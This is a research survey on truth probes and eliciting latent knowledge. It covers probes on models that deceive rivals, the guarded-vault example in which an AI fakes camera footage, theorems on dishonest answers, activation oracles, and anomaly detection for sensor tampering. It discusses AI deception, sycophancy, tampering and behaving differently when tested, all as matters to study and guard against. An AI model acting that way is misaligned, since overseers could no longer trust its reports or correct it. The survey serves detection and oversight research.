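Not every probe trained on allies reversed. In the last two rows, where the model's answers to rivals were unrelated to the secret, the probe mostly followed the truth. Jayabahu also compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B that a developer could not have chosen between by testing only on allies, because both classified every ally trial correctly under one version of the prompt. On the same trials with rivals, the probe trained on that version scored 0.080, and the probe trained on a different version scored 0.986.

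As in the Alice and Bob experiments, the middle layers were safer. In the models whose final-layer probes reversed, probes trained on allies still scored 1.000 at some earlier layer. But a secret written in the prompt is much easier to find than a fact the model has to work out. A probe could read the written bit by the fourth layer, though it may have been reading a copy of the prompt. When Gemma had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, probes trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance until the sixteenth layer, then rose to 1.000. None of the models tested on this version reliably deceived rivals, so the results don't show how well a truth probe would work when a model consistently deceives rivals about an inferred fact.

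### From one topic to another

Negation causes a similar reversal in ordinary factual statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on simple affirmative statements were nearly perfect on new ones from the fourth layer onwards. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 nearly always ranked false statements above true ones, a problem that disappeared in the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) argues that success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe.

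Some reversals may come from the wording alone. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers given only the words of each statement. A classifier trained on statements that one number is larger than another can learn that a large first number usually means "true". That rule fails on statements that one number is smaller than another, where the classifier's accuracy was 0%. A truth probe on Llama-2-13B scored 7% on the same test, hardly better than the word-only classifier. A probe on the 70B model scored 55%, which is close to chance but can't come from the same rule.

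Probes also transfer unevenly between subjects. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers worked across several datasets of factual questions but generally failed on other kinds of task. Most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, which the paper calls nearly orthogonal. That term is loose, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, while random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The tasks could therefore share part of a truth direction even though their probes transfer badly.

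Training a probe on several datasets often helps. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a probe trained only on TruthfulQA, a test whose wrong answers are often common misconceptions, had an AUROC of 0.39 to 0.66 on three other datasets. Joint training raised scores on two of these by 31 and 28 percentage points for Qwen2-7B and by 42 and 33 for Mistral-7B. The older GPT-2 models gained at most 5.2 points. A probe trained on TruthfulQA learns to reject misconceptions, which apparently isn't the same as recognising correct answers elsewhere.

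The results for dishonest models show the same pattern. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B worked well on the other four. They also transferred to some existing honesty tests, but not to sycophantic lying. That failure matters most for separating truth from belief, because a sycophantic answer follows the user's opinion. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well on each, so a shared direction exists, but finding it required labelled examples of sycophancy.

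Post-training, the stage that turns a language model into a chat assistant, seems to have made truth harder for a probe to find. In both Llama and Qwen models, the direction for sycophantic lying was closer to the directions for other kinds of truth before post-training than after it, and probes transferred better between them. Experiments on Chinchilla and T5-FLAN-XXL had suggested the opposite, that instruction training makes truth easier to find, but they inserted a character's opinion into the prompt and did not involve the model's own lies. A developer would have to test each new assistant separately, using known lies.

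### MechELK's reported improvement

*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 78.5% for CCS. Its method finds SAE features that distinguish the correct answer from the wrong ones, keeps those that make the model more likely to give the correct answer, and adds their directions to the activations.

The method uses the correct answer to find the features and to decide which ones to keep, then counts a success when the model gives that answer. The reported accuracy therefore measures how often the method can push a model towards an answer chosen in advance, but someone trying to learn what a model knows would not have the answer.

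The paper also credits CCS to Mallen and colleagues, although Burns and colleagues introduced it. Its account of the Alice and Bob data doesn't match the original work either. It describes 1,200 factual questions with altered models and reports results for Llama-3 models, whereas Mallen and colleagues released twelve datasets, including arithmetic and film or product sentiment, and their models were versions of Pythia, Llama-2 and Mistral. The paper's averages are also wrong, since the six results in its main table average 83.4% for MechELK and 74.0% for CCS. Its results are not usable evidence that SAE features can separate truth from belief.

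### Recovering a secret is a different problem

Other researchers train a model to hide a piece of knowledge and then try to recover it, as in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025). If the secret is a single word, an auditor might find it from an answer that accidentally reveals it or from a feature that responds to the word. Whoever planted the secret can immediately check the guess.

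A truth probe needs a general rule for telling true statements from false ones, which finding a secret word doesn't require. The rule has to keep working on questions where nobody can confirm the answer and where a widely held belief may fit all the training labels as well as the truth does. A method that is excellent at exposing hidden words could therefore still report Alice's opinion as fact.

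## Could reading mechanisms solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

A truth probe can be right about every question people can check and still track what people believe rather than what is true. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the general problem, which is how to train a model to report what it knows even when people would judge its answers wrongly. Researchers usually call this problem ELK.

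### The guarded vault

In their example, an AI system operates the machinery of a building that protects a diamond. The system uses a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge samples of predicted footage, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted footage that model rates highest.

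Some action sequences will be too complicated for anyone to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predicted footage would look perfect, but the predictor could hardly have got it right without representing the picture in some form. Christiano and colleagues want to extract that information by asking whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

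To get an answer, they imagine adding a reporter, a second output that shares the predictor's inner layers. Developers train the reporter on scenes simple enough for people to be sure what happened, and hope that it also answers correctly about the others. At least two reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own representation of the scene into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point that contains the diamond and answers accordingly.
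- The human simulator takes only the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

| What happens | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the footage | Diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The first two rows are the ambiguous set. Developers can't add the third row to the training data, because the people who label it would answer "yes". Adding scenes with clumsy tampering that people notice doesn't help either, because the human simulator would also answer correctly on those. And if people mislabel even a few training scenes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces their mistakes.

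More cameras would make tampering harder, and the measurement tampering benchmark tests a small version of that situation. But Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on extra sensors, because a more capable system might fool all of them. They also consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect a diamond from the system guarding it.

### What the theorems rule out

Friedl and colleagues formalized this story mathematically. They define an answer as honest if it is the one the model considers most probable, given what it observes. An honest answer can still be false, as when a football referee trusts a linesman's mistaken call. But they prove that honest and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable model with enough information. Rewarding true answers would then also reward honesty, although in practice developers can reward only the answers that an evaluator believes.

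Their first theorem covers an evaluator who makes learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the model's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's verdict. Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to the diamond being gone and an 80% probability to the evaluator concluding that it is still there. If an answer scores 1 for matching the evaluator and 0 otherwise, "still there" scores 0.8 on average and "gone" scores 0.2. Every model that maximises its reward will therefore give the dishonest answer. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the evaluator reached the wrong verdict at random 10% of the time, "gone" would score 0.82 on average, so the honest answer would still score higher.

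In the second theorem, the evaluator is always right during training but would make mistakes elsewhere. The proof compares two goals, giving the most probable answer and matching the evaluator. Both goals lead to the same answers in every training situation, so a model that aims to match the evaluator everywhere still gets a perfect training score. A training method that does not favor one model with a perfect score over another may therefore produce the evaluation simulator, Friedl and colleagues' more general name for the human simulator.

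The theorem shows only that the feedback doesn't rule out the simulator, not that the simulator is likely. It also assumes indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define in terms of what the developers know, so it would not apply if the developers had good reason to believe that gradient descent favours direct translators. Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour the direct translator, but argued that the ones they examined were insufficient.

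The other assumptions mostly make the problem easier than it would be in reality. The model and its developers are assumed to divide the world into the same variables, and every question is about the value of one of them and is worded unambiguously. A real predictor might have no single variable that corresponds to "the diamond". The first theorem also requires that the model's answers affect nothing except its reward, which would be false if people acted on the answers.

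*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a model can pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere, then passing a finite set of behavioural tests shows only that it belongs to the class of models that behave well under those tests. More evidence of the same kind won't identify which of those models it is.

Neither result covers methods that use a model's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability-based feedback as a direction for future work. Such methods could still fail, because looking inside the two reporters would help only if someone could recognise which one was the direct translator.

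### Two features with the same description

Marks doubts that someone using SHIFT could tell a feature for "true" from a feature for "true according to smart humans" by reading the passages that activate each one. Both features would respond to the statement that Paris is in France, and neither would respond to the statement that it is in Spain. Marks expects that SHIFT would replace the problem of choosing between two classifiers with an equally hard problem of choosing between two features.

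The features would differ on statements that well-informed people get wrong, but the person inspecting them doesn't know which statements those are. If one feature were active on a claim that every expert rejects, a careful inspector would probably judge it faulty and keep the one that matched expert opinion. SHIFT would then remove the target and leave the confound. There might not even be two features to compare, since SAE training tends to merge concepts that almost always occur together.

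Marks proposes interpreting a feature by its role in a circuit, meaning which features help compute it and which it affects. In the vault, this could expose the human simulator, because its answer depends on the camera picture, as in Marks's argument about measurement tampering. One commenter on the proposal suggested that, for factual questions, it would be similarly suspicious if a feature for the asker's intelligence affected which answer the model gave and not just the phrasing.

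Tracing a circuit works best when it leads back to something recognisable, such as a camera. Otherwise the inspector has to interpret the earlier features too, using the same passages that failed to settle the question. General knowledge is a harder case than the vault example because even an honest model learns most facts from what people have written. Its belief that a distant galaxy exists could reasonably depend on features that represent what astronomers report, so dependence on human opinion doesn't prove that a model is simulating humans.

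The evidence for circuit-role interpretation is also thin. Marks and colleagues automatically catalogued thousands of feature circuits, but Marks describes the work as slapdash. Some of the behaviours the circuits were supposed to explain did not seem real, and the team had no good way to judge the results. Marks left open whether knowing all of a feature's circuits would help anyone understand the feature.

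### Asking a second model what the activations mean

Activation oracles, which Karvonen, Marks and others introduced in 2025, describe activations in ordinary language. An oracle is a copy of a language model that is fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, which developers insert at reserved places in the oracle's prompt. An auditor could ask what information the activations contain without training a new probe for each concept.

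Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, tested oracles on models with a known secret. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game with one of five hidden words (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). In the cooperative version, the model gives clues without saying the word. Training an oracle on a particular model's activations made it worse at reading that model, though the researchers had expected it might become a specialist. The table shows how often different oracles recovered the word from cooperative models fine-tuned only on the game.

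| Model whose activations trained the oracle | Exact word | Word or close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The oracles had become worse at reading particular words, not at reading in general. When a model was hiding both "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a leaf model tended to miss "leaf" and find "moon", and an oracle trained on a moon model did the reverse. The missing word was still present inside the oracle, where a linear probe identified it far more often than the 20% expected by chance. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the word to its answers.

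Bersia and Gaintseva do not identify the exact computation that causes the effect. One plausible explanation is that an oracle learns to ignore a word present in all its training activations because the word never helps it distinguish between answers. The effect was smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the secret, and these models were harder for every oracle to read. The experiments cover only one base model, five words and an artificial kind of secret.

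Still, a developer who suspects a model would naturally want to train an oracle on that model's activations, and the blind spots appeared in oracles trained this way. If the model learned the suspicious information during fine-tuning, an oracle trained on the model before fine-tuning avoids the problem. But there may be no earlier version to use for a belief the model acquired during pretraining on general text.

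A more basic problem is that an oracle is much like the reporter in the vault. It learns from questions whose answers its developers already know, so the labels can't show whether it reports what the activations contain or what a person would expect them to contain. The hidden words don't test this, since the researchers chose the words and could check every answer. Bersia and Gaintseva also mention Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, where one model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs it from the description. That approach doesn't need labelled answers, but "this is true" and "experts believe this" might produce equally good reconstructions for nearly every statement.

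### Detecting a change of mechanism without naming it

Eliciting latent knowledge may not require knowing which feature means "true". In the vault's training scenes, the camera shows a diamond because a diamond is there. If it later shows one because of a fake picture, a different process inside the predictor should produce the same prediction. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the vault example, describes the approach of looking for usual predictions made for unusual reasons in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*.

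This lets developers compare mechanisms instead of interpreting them, and they need only a set of scenes they trust. However, an unusual reason can be harmless. For example, the diamond might have stayed in the vault because the system stopped a thief with equipment that never appeared in training.

One way to separate the two cases would be to delete part of the plan and predict the footage again. Half-finished tampering should look inconsistent, with a diamond on one camera and an empty pedestal on another. Half of an honest defence might lose the diamond, but the cameras would still agree. But the test would also flag an honest system that was protecting the cameras from a thief who wanted to fake them, because the thief would manage to fake only some of the cameras once half of the defence was gone.

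In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested several detectors on models like those in the Alice and Bob experiments. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none was effective for all models and tasks. The researchers think the technique may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

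### A composite number that passes for prime

All these methods assume that someone could, in principle, tell two mechanisms apart in a reasonable amount of time. In the Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks what would happen if this were false. The closest example of such a failure he had found comes from tests for prime numbers.

The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime without looking for its factors. It picks a random number a below n, divides aⁿ by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes. The number 15 fails with a = 2, because dividing 2¹⁵ by 15 leaves a remainder of 8.

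But 561 passes for every a, although it equals 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of a coincidence about its factors. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then a to the power p − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. For 3, 11 and 17, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, all of which divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any of these primes that doesn't divide a. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a leave the same remainder when divided by 3, by 11 and by 17, and therefore also when divided by their product, 561.

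Mathematicians call such composites Carmichael numbers. They are rare, with seven below 10,000 compared with 1,229 primes, so anyone who tests numbers at random will hardly ever find one. But an extra requirement can rule out the primes. For example, no prime greater than 3 is divisible by 3, so a search for a number greater than 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes the Fermat test for every a will find only Carmichael numbers, starting with 561.

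In Christiano's analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to good-looking camera footage, primes to situations that really are good, and Carmichael numbers to tampering. A predictor might be accurate in almost every ordinary situation, but a search for perfect footage will still end in tampering if honest plans that produce such footage are hard to find and tampering is easier.

For prime numbers, a better test exists. The Miller-Rabin test uses the fact that 1 has only two square roots when the calculation involves remainders on division by a prime p. If x² leaves a remainder of 1, then p divides x² − 1, which is (x − 1)(x + 1). A prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors, so x leaves a remainder of either 1 or p − 1. The test starts from the exponent n − 1 and keeps halving it, looking for a square root of 1 that a prime wouldn't allow. With n = 561 and a = 2, it gives:

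| Power | Remainder on division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

The square of 67 is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1. So 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561 that is neither 1 nor 560, which proves that 561 is composite. It also gives two factors of 561, because 561 divides 66 × 68 but neither number alone. The largest number that divides both 66 and 561 is 33, and the largest that divides both 68 and 561 is 17. Of the 560 possible values of a, only 10 would fail to show that 561 is composite.

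Prime numbers are therefore not a true case of indistinguishable mechanisms. But training could find something like the Fermat test and never find anything like the more complicated Miller-Rabin test, and there is no obvious automatic way to get from the first to the second. Mathematicians had the Fermat test long before the 1970s, when they first found an efficient test without this weakness.

### How likely is a general guarantee?

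If tampering were like a Carmichael number and no better test existed, interpretability could not detect it, because no efficient procedure would separate the real diamonds from the faked ones, however well someone understood the predictor. Rewarding honest answers would fail too, because gradient descent can't train a network to perform a computation that doesn't exist. It would also be unclear whether the model had any latent knowledge to elicit. Christiano grants that one might say such a model doesn't know that it is tampering, but thinks developers should still try to prevent the resulting disaster.

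ARC hoped to prove that sufficiently different mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently. Christiano had not found a function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known efficient way to distinguish them. This was only weak evidence for the claim, partly because nobody had defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough for others to look for counterexamples. It would also be surprising if one rule held for every possible computation. Christiano guessed about a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

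If the answer is no, developers would still have other options. They could make sensors so secure that tampering is harder than protecting the diamond, though Christiano was uneasy about this because people would be relying on a permanent physical advantage over systems that would tamper if they could. They could also make accidental tampering practically impossible, then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the part of the system that proposes actions. A third option is to define what it means for a model to know what is happening and check that it does, since a model that represents the vault in detail may be quite unlike a bare primality test.

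The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since made mechanistic anomaly detection less central to its work. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, written by one of its researchers, lists it as an optional part of the plan that is mostly on hold. Nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the researcher could not begin to explain how it would work, although some colleagues remain optimistic.

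The main effort now goes into predicting a network's behaviour from its weights instead of from test runs. Suppose someone wants to know what share of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, and finds that 60 out of 100 sampled numbers do. Extrapolating from the sample gives 60%. A mechanistic estimate starts from a reason to expect about half and corrects it only for the 100 numbers checked, so it stays at almost exactly 50%. The starting assumption could be wrong, but the estimate doesn't depend on unchecked cases resembling the checked ones. Assuming that resemblance would be a mistake with a human simulator, because its answers are perfect on every scene that people can check.

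Reading a finished model may not always be enough, according to the same account. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer learns nothing from its code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, analysing them after training would be hopeless. ARC therefore plans to monitor training and record new structure as it appears in the weights. A developer who downloads a finished model would not have that record.

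In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano, who has returned to ARC as its executive director, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which Christiano considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the behaviour through training, which Christiano puts at less than 50-50. Such explanations could help predict, for example, that a model tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The earlier 20% was for a different question, whether a mathematical claim is true.

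### Describing a better evaluator

Developers could also try to use the human simulator's skill at modelling evaluators. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to every training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any the model has encountered, and hope the model answers as that evaluator would want. The method doesn't require access to the model's internals.

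In the first experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political texts written from four viewpoints, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative, and labelled each text with its viewpoint. They then used the label "unbiased", which had not appeared in training. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the answers as even-handed, compared with 49.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same texts and 49.4% after training with shuffled labels, so the labels' meaning evidently mattered. But the original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the method prevented only part of the damage from the biased texts.

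The second experiment concerned sycophancy. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to judge a user's answer to a simple addition problem, and its reward depended on how suggestible the evaluator was, a number s that the prompt described:

| User's answer | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | s |
| Right | "Correct" | 1 or s, whichever is larger |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0 |

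During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Afterwards, the researchers told the model that the evaluator was not suggestible at all. It accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. Six of the nine training runs produced models that responded strongly to the description, while the other three produced models that remained sycophantic.

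This experiment was easier than the vault problem because part of the training rewarded the behaviour the researchers wanted. Whenever s was below 1, the model earned more by correcting a wrong answer than by accepting it. A model without descriptions could not tell when s was below 1. If s was spread evenly over its range, accepting a wrong answer earned 1 on average, the same as correcting it, which may be why ordinary training changed so little.

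Harris and colleagues present both experiments as small proofs of concept, and in both, people can recognise a good answer. For the vault, the developers would have to describe an evaluator who always knows where the diamond is. They could never reward a correct answer about a successfully faked scene, so Friedl and colleagues' second theorem would still apply. Given the description, the model might report the diamond's position, or it might work out what an exceptionally clever person would conclude from the footage.
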